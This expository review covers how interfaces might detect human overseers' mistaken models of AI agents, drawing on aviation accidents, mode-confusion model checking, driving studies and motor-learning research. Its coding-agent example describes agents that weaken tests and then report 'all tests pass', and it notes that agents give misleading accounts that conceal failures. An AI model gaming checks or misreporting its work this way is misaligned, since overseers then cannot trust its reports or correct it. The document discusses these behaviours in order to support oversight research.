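# Detecting when human overseers hold a mistaken model of the AI they supervise

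## What an overseer's model of an AI is, and how it can be wrong

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. An overseer is a person who is responsible for this monitoring and can approve, correct or stop what the system does. The overseer may be a radiologist who reviews a program's reading of brain scans, or a software developer who lets an AI agent write code and then approves the result.

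Overseers rarely have time to check everything, so they decide what to check and what to approve without checking based on what they expect the AI to do. If those expectations are false, even an alert and experienced overseer can approve something they should have rejected. The practical question is whether an oversight interface, the software a person uses to supervise an AI, could detect the false expectation before it does harm.

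Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that high-risk AI systems reach their users in a form that enables overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

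### From internal models to the overseer's model

When someone picks up an empty milk carton they thought was full, their arm flies up because they had prepared for a heavier weight. Researchers on movement explain this with the idea of an internal model, which a person's mind uses to predict how a tool, a body or a system will respond. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, in *Internal models in the cerebellum*, distinguish forward models, which predict the consequences of an action, from inverse models, which supply the command for a desired movement. An overseer needs something closer to a forward model, to predict what the AI will do when given an instruction. *Forecast or Fall*, a paper on how people keep their balance, adds the notion of error, the difference between the sensation a person expected and the one they felt, which can drive the person to adapt.

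Some scientists doubt that the brain holds explicit models of this sort, and *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* argues this at length. That dispute is about mechanisms in the nervous system. Whichever side is right, overseers have expectations of the AI and reveal them in what they say and choose.

Researchers in human-computer interaction use the term mental model for the same broad idea. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, asks near its start, "Models of what, held by whom?" The question matters here because engineers also call the AI itself a model. The overseer's model is the overseer's mental model of the AI, covering its abilities, aims, permissions, current state and typical failures. A model mismatch is a difference between what the overseer's model predicts and what the AI does.

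### A developer and the report "all tests pass"

Suppose a developer supervises a coding agent, an AI system that accepts a goal in ordinary language, then edits files and runs programs until it has finished. The project has tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. When the agent finishes a job, it reports "all tests pass". The developer believes these reports are right 95% of the time, but the true figure is 70%.

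A report counts as right here if all of the project's original tests pass when rerun independently on the finished code. Out of a hundred reports, the developer expects five to be false, but thirty are. Calibration is how closely a person's belief about an AI's reliability matches its actual reliability, and this developer's belief is off by 25 percentage points. Reliance is accepting an AI's output or action without independently checking it, as the developer does each time they approve the code without rerunning the tests.

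The numbers above are invented, but some developers do have this habit. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise coding agents at work. Several took passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, and one had the agent run the tests and show the results, because results are quicker to read than code. Such reports can mislead because coding agents may modify their own tests, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out. If an agent weakens a test and then reports passing it, the report is literally true but wrong by the standard above.

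The developers in those interviews assumed both that the tests had passed and that passing tests meant the code was good. The 95% and 70% figures concern only the first assumption. The second can be false even when the first is true, because tests cover only what their writer thought to test.

### Four things to be wrong about

The developer's 95% figure is an error about reliability, meaning how often the AI is right. An overseer can also know the correct average and still be wrong about reliability. A second developer might know that 70% of the reports are right but assume that the false ones are spread evenly across the project, when nearly all of them concern database code.

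An overseer can also be wrong about the AI's aims, meaning the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about. Suppose the developer thinks the agent is working towards a feature that works, when in practice it is working towards a clean test result. On easy jobs, both aims lead to the same behaviour. Then a test proves hard to satisfy, and the agent edits the test. The developer predicted the wrong act, whether or not the agent wants anything. The agent doesn't have to be devious for this error to occur. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* also observes that coding agents infer intent that their users have left unstated, and they can infer it wrongly.

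An overseer can also be wrong about an AI's access, meaning what it can reach and what its permissions allow. A developer may believe that an agent can edit only one project folder when it is running under the developer's own login and can write to the company's live database. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied 31 people who thought aloud while using two AI agents. It lists "mental-model misalignment" among five barriers to using the agents, and links it partly to plans and boundaries that the agents don't show. It links another barrier, premature trust, to users handing over credentials.

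An overseer can be wrong about the AI's current state, which covers what it is doing now and what it has already done. For example, a developer may think the agent is waiting for approval of a plan when it has already begun to carry the plan out. Aviation researchers call this type of error mode confusion. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed risked a slower version of it. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful stand-in for its work and paid little attention to the steps in between, so if the agent departed from the plan partway through, they would have a false picture of the code.

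The four errors differ in how easily an interface could find the right answer to compare with the overseer's. Permissions are listed in a configuration file, and a log should show the agent's recent actions. A single well-placed probe (a question or test case that reveals what the overseer expects the AI to do) might expose a mistake about either. Mistakes about reliability are harder to detect, because someone has to check many reports to learn that the true figure is 70%. Mistakes about aims are harder still, because no file lists the agent's aims and the evidence comes mainly from occasions when two possible aims would lead it to act differently.

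### Other reasons for a bad approval

Suppose the developer approves a change and the tests turn out to fail. A false belief about the agent would explain the approval, but so would several other causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Gaube and colleagues offer a scheme that helps sort them. They describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides, and intervenes, which changes what there is to monitor next. Monitoring resembles picking a signal out of noise, with the overseer gathering cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. It succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires a workable action and an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to act. The scheme is conceptual and came out of a 2025 research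 seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried it on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control.

The first precondition fails when the overseer lacks information about the present situation. The developer knows that the agent's reports are often false and always reads the test log, but this time the interface cuts the log off before the failures. The developer's general picture of the agent is accurate, so correcting it further would not help.

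In a case of inattention, the full log is on the screen, but the developer has answered forty approval requests since lunch and clicks without reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as approval fatigue. If asked how often the agent's reports are right, the developer would still say 70%.

A wrong model is mainly a problem of interpretation, as when the developer reads "all tests pass" and takes it as near-certain. But interpretation also covers more than the overseer's model, since Gaube and colleagues list judgmental biases and the perceived consequences of errors as influences on it, alongside prior beliefs and experience. A wrong model also does harm at the earlier stage, because people look where they expect trouble. A developer who thinks the reports are 95% reliable may never open the log, and from outside this is hard to tell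 from inattention.

Sometimes an overseer has different priorities rather than a mistaken model of the AI. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was happy with "letting the agent just run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. A person can do that with an accurate idea of how often the agent fails. An employer who objects would then be disagreeing about how much failures matter. The documentation template that Gaube and colleagues propose accordingly lists an overseer's intentions (goals and priorities) separately from the overseer's competence.

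Trust as an attitude is also distinct from an overseer's model of an AI. A developer may say they deeply distrust AI and still expect 95% of the agent's reports to be accurate, while a colleague who likes working with the agent expects 70%. A trust rating on a five-point scale can't be compared directly with the agent's record. Reliance doesn't reliably indicate trust either, because people also rely on an AI when they can't check its work. One interviewee told Dhanorkar and colleagues, about working with an unfamiliar code library, "I usually will have to trust the model." *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from 12 regular users of generative AI. They described checking less in large part because the stakes were low or they lacked time, and often not because of a general tendency to trust the AI.

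### What an interface has to go on

Let *s* be a situation, meaning the task, the instructions and the current code. Let *f*(*s*) be what the AI does in that situation or, if its behaviour varies, the probability of each thing it might do. The overseer's prediction of *f*(*s*) is *f̃*(*s*). A mismatch is any situation where *f̃*(*s*) differs from *f*(*s*). In the example, a report has a 0.70 chance of being right under *f* and a 0.95 chance under *f̃*.

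The interface has no access to *f̃*. It can record only the overseer's actions, such as approving, rejecting, opening a log or rerunning a test, and any answers the overseer gives to probes. An action *a* depends on the overseer's model, on the information *o* that the overseer has taken in, and on the costs *c* that the overseer attaches to mistakes and to checking:

*a* = *D*(*f̃*, *o*, *c*)

*D* is the way the overseer turns all this into a decision. An interface records *a* but only part of *o*, since it records what it displayed and not what the person read. Many combinations of *f̃*, *o* and *c* produce the same click on "approve". Identifiability is the question of whether the available data can show which combination produced it.

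The visible behaviour may reveal little, as an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests. Thirty-six people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the researchers had arranged for the agent to produce a silent defect, meaning code that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions, but 43 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result went unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

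In 65 of the 71 cases, these overseers did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an example that came with the task. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish overseers who fixed the defect from those who missed it. If anything, those who fixed it looked less busy, spending about 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for the others.

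The 43 failures do not all show that participants had a wrong model of the agent. The confidence ratings were about the finished solution rather than the agent. Success also rose with programming skill, from 17% of defects among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers, so some participants probably could not have found the fault whatever they believed about the agent. The result still counts against any interface that treats a person's activity or confidence as proof of sound oversight.

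A mismatch is worth detecting only when it would change a decision, that is, when replacing *f̃* with *f*, with *o* and *c* unchanged, would lead the overseer to act differently. Suppose the developer thinks the tests are worth rerunning whenever reports are right less than 80% of the time. Reports are actually right 70% of the time, but the developer believes the figure is 95%, so they skip reruns that their own standard calls for. If the tests take all night and the code is for a one-off demonstration, the threshold might be 50%, and the developer would skip the rerun even with an accurate belief. Underestimating the agent can also waste time, since a developer who believes a 95% reliable agent is right only 50% of the time will spend hours rerunning tests that nearly always pass.

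Both functions also change over time. The company behind the agent may release a new version, which changes *f* but leaves *f̃* as it was. A silent update is a change to a deployed AI that alters its behaviour without public disclosure, so the overseer has to discover the shift from experience. The update rate measures how quickly a person does this, as the share of the mismatch they correct after each new observation. If one false report lowers the developer's estimate from 95% to 90%, the gap to the truth shrinks from 25 points to 20, an update rate of 20%.

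### Why current agents make the problem pressing

Overseers of earlier AI systems mostly judged single outputs, such as a risk score. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent requires more of the person, who has to keep track of the agent's goals, current state and past actions across many steps, from a stream of plans, tool calls and reasoning that arrives faster than anyone can review it. Often the same person is also the user, who wants the job finished. The argument comes from a position paper that draws on other people's studies. Its central claim, that overseeing AI wears down the abilities oversight needs, concerns more than false beliefs about one agent, but its account of what an overseer must keep in mind covers much of what an overseer's model contains.

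Agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, including reasoning that does not match what drove their actions and reports that conceal failures. An overseer who learns about an agent mainly from its reports is therefore relying on a flawed record. If the developer in the example never reruns the tests, a hundred reports of "all tests pass" will look like a hundred successes, and the 95% will seem justified.

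Overseers cannot always check an AI's work directly. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent as the main developer of a live healthcare platform. She could not have built the platform alone, and she could not realistically supervise the agent by reading all of the platform's code.

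## Accidents and driving studies in which operators misunderstood their automation

Much automation has modes, settings that determine what it controls and how. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is mistaken about which mode is active. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, class it as a kind of automation surprise, in which an automated system behaves differently than its operator expects. Sarter and Woods, who study how pilots work with cockpit automation, described the experience in the title of a 1995 paper, "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?"

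In *A Second Interview Excerpt*, an airline pilot describes a mild case. When told to climb, the pilot sometimes pushes a knob that should be pulled, then wonders thirty seconds later why the aircraft is still level. Pushing works only when a separate steering setting is in a compatible mode, and the pilot has forgotten that it isn't. The cockpit's mode display would show this, but the pilot admits to not always looking at it.

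### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concludes that the flying pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation led him to unintentionally switch off automatic speed control.

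The pilot was a captain who had moved to the 777 from the Airbus A320. An instructor sat beside him, and a relief first officer observed. The captain misunderstood the autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers. In speed mode, it adjusts thrust to keep the airspeed the pilots have selected. In hold mode, its motors have no power, so the levers stay where the pilot leaves them.

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot wanted to descend faster. He selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. He had recently set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into hold.

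The pilot expected the autothrottle to resume controlling the speed once he let go of the levers. He also expected it to add power by itself if the speed fell too low, a protection he associated with the Airbus. The 777 had a similar feature, but it did not work in hold mode. The timings here follow the extracts from the NTSB's full report in Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* (2020).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
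|---|---|
| 84 | The pilot selects flight level change and the automation starts a climb |
| 77 | The levers reach idle and the autothrottle enters hold |
| 72 | The pilot selects an approach speed of 137 knots |
| 35 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at 137 knots, with the engines at idle |
| 27 | The speed drops below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing |
| 11 | A caution chime sounds at 114 knots |
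| 7 | The instructor pushes the levers forward |

The word "HOLD" appeared at the top of both pilots' main displays, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds, but none of the three men noticed it. NTSB investigator William Bramble told a safety conference that the crew's belief in the autothrottle had influenced where they looked. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the flying pilot took at least 24.

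Some routine actions could have exposed or corrected the problem in time. Asiana's procedures required pilots to call out mode selections. If the pilot had said "flight level change", the instructor, who was busy with the flaps, might have checked the display. At 500 feet the idle engines and the steep descent both broke the airline's rules for continuing a landing, so the crew should have climbed away whatever they believed about the autothrottle. Each pilot also had a flight director, which shows how to steer the aircraft. Turning both off together would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode even if the crew hadn't known about the problem, but they turned off only one.

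An interface might also have inferred the false belief from the pilot's behaviour. He had selected 137 knots but left the thrust levers at idle as the speed fell below that. This was about 24 seconds before the last point at which, in the NTSB's tests, abandoning the landing would probably have avoided the impact. But a pilot who understood hold mode and was too tired or busy to watch the speed would have done the same. The NTSB lists fatigue, workload and expectancy among the reasons for the poor monitoring.

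The distinction matters a great deal for training, since a well-rested pilot with the same false belief could make the same mistake. It hardly matters for an alarm, because low speed with idle engines near the ground justifies a warning in either case. The chime came late because it belonged to a system meant to prevent stalls in cruise. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called for low-energy alerts that account for the phase of flight.

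### What other pilots knew

After the crash, investigators asked other Asiana pilots questions that in effect tested their understanding of the autothrottle. They asked one instructor to imagine selecting flight level change while descending through 2,000 feet, with the panel altitude set to 3,000. He correctly predicted that the airplane would climb. But he thought that if the pilot pulled the thrust levers back, the autothrottle would stay in speed mode and push them forward again on release. Of three other instructors asked about a similar sequence, two correctly said the autothrottle would go into hold, and one didn't know. Another instructor, who had taught Asiana's pilots in simulators since 2006, had learned only in 2012 that hold gave no protection against low speed.

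These interviews covered a handful of people, many of them chosen because they had flown with the crew, and some may have learned the answer from the accident itself. There is also evidence from outside the airline. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt described an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 who was alarmed in 2010 when a Boeing 787, whose autothrottle logic was essentially the same, did not maintain its speed.

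A retrospective from Informa Markets explains why the rule is hard to guess. If pilots disconnect the autothrottle completely, it will reconnect and add thrust when the speed gets low, but it won't add thrust if they leave it connected in hold. The retrospective adds that Boeing's manuals did not mention this, whereas Asiana's chief pilot told investigators that the operating manual did. One of Asiana's ground instructors said he had warned the accident pilot's class about the behaviour, though he called it an "anomaly" when Boeing had designed the system to work that way. If his account is right, the pilot had been told about the behaviour but did not apply that knowledge on the accident flight.

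Bramble also cited a 2012 study in which 60 percent of pilots said they had not felt fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown with it in service for about three months. Comfort is weak evidence of correct understanding, since a person can be comfortable with a false belief. The Asiana pilot told investigators that he was not confident in his understanding of the 777's automation. Asking about his confidence might have shown that he needed help, but not what he misunderstood.

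### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to deal with a system that their training had left out, whereas the Asiana pilot misunderstood one he knew he was using. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted during manual flight with the flaps up, when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilot countered it with the trim switches and the reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later.

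In October 2018 a false sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few of these movements. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

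Flying reports that Boeing omitted training on MCAS because it assumed pilots would recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault with its own procedure. Boeing assessed the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. In the real events, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as alerts about speed and altitude. Boeing therefore had a mistaken model of the pilots, and its test left out the conditions that would have exposed the mistake.

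On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault and landed safely. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew flew on with manual trim. He worked out what to switch off without knowing that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew also discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was reconnected shortly before the crash.

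An interface could use an overseer's repeated corrections as evidence of a mistaken model. Someone who keeps reversing the same automatic action without disabling its source may not know what the source is or how to stop it. Questioning pilots could have uncovered the gap in their knowledge only if the people writing the questions had thought MCAS worth asking about, and Boeing had decided that pilots did not need to be taught about it.

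### Hindsight and the missing comparison group

An accident investigation starts with a crash and works backwards, which can make ordinary decisions look exceptional. The Asiana crew should have abandoned the landing at 500 feet, but the NTSB notes that crews go on to land in about 97 percent of unstable approaches, so the decision to continue was not unusual in itself.

The same caution applies to the pilot's belief about the autothrottle. If the misunderstanding was as common as Sumwalt thought, many other pilots had it and landed safely. Measuring how much it raised the risk would require comparing pilots with and without it on similar approaches, and an accident report covers only one flight. Sumwalt, in a partly dissenting statement, held that the pilot's false expectation had created the conditions for the crash. In its official probable cause, the board listed four failings by the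 crew, including the unintended loss of speed control, and treated the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor. Sumwalt and the board had the same evidence, and a single accident can't show which of them weighed the belief correctly.

Interviews after a crash have their own weaknesses. The pilot could not remember whether he had pressed the button for flight level change. He and the instructor both said that the two flight directors had been off together, but the aircraft's recorder showed otherwise. Investigators could not check his stated beliefs against a recording. His account is plausible because it fits his actions and at least one colleague made the same wrong prediction about how the automation would behave.

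### Searching a design for mode confusion

Analysts can look for mode confusion before anyone flies the aircraft. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes the automation and the operator's model of it as two state machines. A state machine is a list of possible states, with rules for how each input moves the system from one to another. A program called a model checker then runs the two machines together through every possible sequence of inputs to find any after which they no longer match.

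A simplified version of Rushby's main example needs only three states for the autopilot. The aircraft is climbing, and the autopilot may have no altitude limit, have a limit armed, or be levelling off at the limit. Three inputs matter:

- Arming a limit moves the autopilot from "no limit" to "limit armed".
- Coming near the chosen altitude moves it from "limit armed" to "levelling off".
- Changing the climb rate while it is levelling off moves it back to "no limit".

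In all other cases the input leaves the state unchanged. The pilot's model is simpler still and has only two states, limit on and limit off. Arming turns the limit on, and the other two inputs don't affect it. The pilot's model agrees with the autopilot if its limit is on exactly when the autopilot is in "limit armed" or "levelling off".

| Input | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No limit | Limit off |
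| Pilot arms the limit | Limit armed | Limit on |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | Limit on |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | No limit | Limit on |

The program tries all three inputs from the starting pair of states, then from each new pair it reaches. It finds a disagreement after the third input in the table, and no shorter sequence produces one. The pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude, but it will keep climbing. If a designer changes the last rule so that a new climb rate returns the autopilot to "limit armed", the program finds only three reachable pairs, and the two machines agree in all of them.

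This happened to a real crew in a NASA simulator study. The captain adjusted the climb rate a tenth of a second after the autopilot had begun to level off for 5,000 feet. As the aircraft climbed past that altitude, he said, "Oops, it didn't arm". The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. He had armed the limit, so he was also wrong about why the aircraft kept climbing.

Rushby's fuller version found the sequence in 0.24 seconds. Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by hand and suggested a repair. When Rushby added it, the program found that pressing the altitude-hold button would now cancel the limit, contrary to the pilot's model. Undoing that part of the repair exposed a third conflict, which arose when the pilot pressed the arming button twice. After one more change, the program checked all seven reachable states and found no further conflicts.

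Rushby also added a forgetful pilot by letting the state of the pilot's model flip at random, which produced many conflicts. When he then added a light that showed whether the limit was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action, the pilot's model was correct after each action. Designers of an oversight interface could use the same approach to check whether a display gives an overseer who reads it enough information to recover from a memory lapse.

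The method finds designs that are likely to mislead people, but it cannot identify a particular person who has been misled. Rushby says he needs only a plausible model, which might come from training materials or human factors specialists, rather than any individual operator's. He also leaves out attention and the difficulty of recalling the right model, both of which mattered on the Asiana flight. Still, each conflict suggests a good probe. A trainer could describe the sequence in the table and ask a pilot whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. The answer would show which of the two machines is closer to the pilot's beliefs.

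Rushby suggests checking an operator's model of one aircraft against the design of another, to see what conversion training should cover. Comparing the A320 and the 777 this way might have drawn attention to the missing protection in hold. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied model checking to a system for drivers and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for a clear interface.

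For AI agents, the method best suits permissions and approval settings, because a small set of states can describe whether a coding agent may edit files, run commands or use the network. Nobody can list everything the agent might write, so the method would do little to expose overseers' mistaken beliefs about the agent's reliability or aims.

### What drivers learn and forget

Driving studies provide the comparison groups that accident reports lack. Beggiato and Krems's 2013 simulator study examined adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver must sometimes take over. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's doctoral thesis, reports that 51 drivers, in three matched groups of 17, drove the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway three times in six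 weeks. All used the same system, but one group had read a correct description of it, another a description that left out its problems, and the third a description that included problems that never occurred.

With experience, the other two groups' mental models moved towards those of the correctly informed group. Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers and, from a lower starting point, among those who had read about non-existent problems. It fell steadily and did not recover among drivers who had not been told about the real problems, so trust can fall even as a driver's understanding improves.

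*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) also examined mental models and trust separately. Among its 26 participants, users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, while their trust had no detectable effect. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

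In Beggiato's simulator study, drivers' behaviour also reflected their model of the system. Throughout each drive, participants worked on a visual task unrelated to driving, and the researchers counted how often they completed it. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task as they approached situations the cruise control might not handle. Drivers who had not been told about such situations cut back only on later drives, after they had experienced one. The groups drove the same road with the same system, so the difference on the first drive can be attributed to what they had read. An interface that monitors a single overseer has no comparison group, so it would need data on which situations call for more attention and how that person usually divides it.

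Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered also tended to fade from their mental models. In the simulator, this often made the models more accurate, because some of those problems did not exist. In the thesis's road study, fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. Limitations they had not encountered again tended to fade from their models, which is more worrying here because these limitations were real and might matter on another road.

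The thesis recommends reminding drivers of such limitations periodically. An overseer who passes a knowledge test at the start may later forget a rare failure because the system has been working well, which is also a reason to repeat the test. The cruise control never changed during the simulator study, so the results do not cover drivers whose system is updated.

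## Movement and tool experiments on how internal models are learned and revised

The cruise control studies followed drivers' mental models over weeks. Studies of reaching can track how a person's internal model changes with each movement, hundreds of times in a session, because the way people move shows what they expect to happen. These reaching studies have also produced exact rules for how quickly a wrong model improves.

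### Reaching while a robot pushes the hand

In the standard experiment, a person grips the handle of a robot arm and moves it to targets on a screen. After some ordinary practice, the robot's motors start to push the hand off course. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, trained eight people this way. The push depended on the hand's speed and direction, so nobody could feel it until they began to reach.

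When the robot began to push, the hand at first veered away from the target, stopped, and hooked back towards it. Over 1,000 reaches, the paths straightened until they looked much like those from before the pushing began. Some people described intense effort during the first 250 reaches, but by the end many said they no longer felt the push.

The participants could have straightened their paths either by learning to predict the push or by stiffening their arms against it. To find out which, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi turned the motors off without warning on about one reach in ten. A stiff arm would still travel straight, but a person who had learned to push back against an expected force would miss on the opposite side. The participants did miss on that side, along paths that were roughly mirror images of their earliest errors, and the misses grew as training went on. Researchers call such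 a miss an after-effect.

In the notation introduced earlier, *f* is what the robot does and *f̃* is what the person expects it to do. Turning off the motors changes *f* before *f̃* can adjust. The after-effect is therefore a mismatch the researchers created on purpose, and its direction and size show what the person expected without anyone having to ask.

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi also tested people in a part of the workspace where they had never felt the push. After-effects appeared there too, so the participants had not just memorised a force for each place. They expected the same twist at the shoulder and elbow as in training, even when the robot pushed the hand exactly as it had before. One typical participant's paths had a correlation of 0.91 with undisturbed reaches when the new forces matched the old ones at the joints, but only 0.62 when they matched at the hand. Both expectations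 fitted the training forces equally well, so the difference showed only when people moved to a new place.

Researchers still dispute what people learn in this task. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, repeated the comparison between early errors and after-effects and found the mirror pattern absent or much weaker than computational models predict. They suggest that people learn to aim at a shifted target instead of learning a new link between goals and commands. Practice changes what people do on either account, but an after-effect alone doesn't show which part of their knowledge has changed.

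A second version of the experiment replaces the push with an on-screen cursor that moves at an angle to the hand, perhaps 30 degrees clockwise, so the person has to aim to the other side of the target to hit it. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory prediction errors, not performance errors, update memories in visuomotor adaptation*, told participants how to counter the rotation by aiming at a neighbouring target. Participants followed the instruction but then drifted away from the main target. Their aim had been right, but the cursor still did not go where they had sent their hand, and that difference kept changing their movements. A person's habits can therefore keep changing in response to other errors even when the person knows the correct answer.

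### A rule for learning from each error

*Motor Learning*, an entry in MIT Press's Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares the movement system to a thermostat, which adjusts its output according to the gap between the actual and the desired temperature. The simplest mathematical version has one rate of learning:

*x*(*n* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*n*) + *b* · (*p* − *x*(*n*))

Here *n* is the trial number, and *p* is the size of the disturbance, such as a 30-degree rotation. The person compensates for an amount *x*(*n*) of the disturbance on trial *n*, starting from zero, which leaves an error of *p* − *x*(*n*). The learning rate *b* is the share of that error the person corrects after each trial, so it is an update rate in the sense used earlier. The retention factor *a* is the share of earlier learning that survives to the next trial. If *a* is below 1, the person forgets some of what they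 learned and drifts back towards their old way of moving.

With a rotation of 30 degrees, *b* = 0.2 and *a* = 1, the first reach misses by 30 degrees. The person corrects a fifth of that error, 6 degrees, so the second reach misses by 24 degrees. Correcting a fifth of the remaining error brings the third miss down to 19.2 degrees. Each error is 80% of the one before, so the error after *n* trials is 30 × 0.8ⁿ degrees.

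| Trials completed | Remaining error, *a* = 1 | Remaining error, *a* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0° | 30.0° |
| 1 | 24.0° | 24.0° |
| 5 | 9.8° | 10.6° |
| 10 | 3.2° | 5.0° |
| 20 | 0.3° | 2.9° |
| 50 | 0.0° | 2.7° |

A small amount of forgetting changes where learning ends. With *a* = 0.98, progress stops once the person forgets as much between trials as they gain from the next error. Setting *x*(*n* + 1) equal to *x*(*n*) gives the error at that point:

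*p* · (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *b*) = 30 × 0.02 / 0.22 ≈ 2.7 degrees

From then on, the person loses about half a degree between reaches and regains about as much from each miss. Their performance is steady and more practice won't improve it, but their internal model is still wrong. Stable behaviour is therefore weak evidence that someone has learned a system correctly.

These values are realistic for some tasks. Cheng and Sabes (2007) found in *Calibration of visually guided reaching is driven by error-corrective learning* that people corrected at least 20% of the error they saw on each movement, even though they did not know the researchers had shifted the image. Their learning also decayed towards its starting point, as it does in the rule when *a* is less than 1.

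### Fast and slow learning

The one-rate rule doesn't explain why people adapt to a disturbance faster the second time, even after their performance has returned to normal in between. Under the rule, a person whose *x* is back at zero would learn at the same speed as a beginner.

*Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* (Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr, 2006) proposes that two processes learn from the same error at once and that their outputs add together. In the model that best fitted the data, the fast process corrected 21% of each error and kept 59% of its learning from one trial to the next. The slow process corrected 2% and kept 99.2%. After ten trials without error, less than 1% of the fast learning would remain, compared with about 92% of the slow learning.

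Smith and colleagues tested an odd prediction of the two-process account on 14 people. Participants made about 130 reaches against a force in one direction, then 15 against the opposite force, which wiped out their visible learning. The robot then confined the hand to a narrow, straight virtual channel. Participants made almost no errors there to learn from, but the robot could measure how hard they pressed against the channel's walls, which showed the force they expected.

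On the first reaches in the channel, participants pressed against neither side, or slightly in the direction they had learned last. Over the next 10 to 20 reaches, their expectation of the first force came back without any new experience of that force, then slowly faded. According to the two-process account, participants had never unlearned the first force. Instead, a slow memory of it and a fast memory of its opposite had cancelled out, and when the fast memory decayed, the slow one affected their reaches again. A single test immediately after the second force would have found no sign of the old expectation.

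Two rates are probably too few to explain learning over longer periods. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* points out that most studies supporting the two-rate account cover a few hundred movements at most, whereas people practise skills for months or years. Its results favour additional, slower processes.

### When people learn more from an error

The rules so far treat the learning rate as fixed. People would have reason to vary it, because correcting for the last error helps only if the next trial is similar. In *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning*, Herzfeld, Vaswani and colleagues (2014) had three groups of nine people reach against forces that changed direction rarely, sometimes or often. The forces averaged zero for every group. At intervals, all the groups received the same test push, and the researchers measured how much each person's own force changed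 afterwards.

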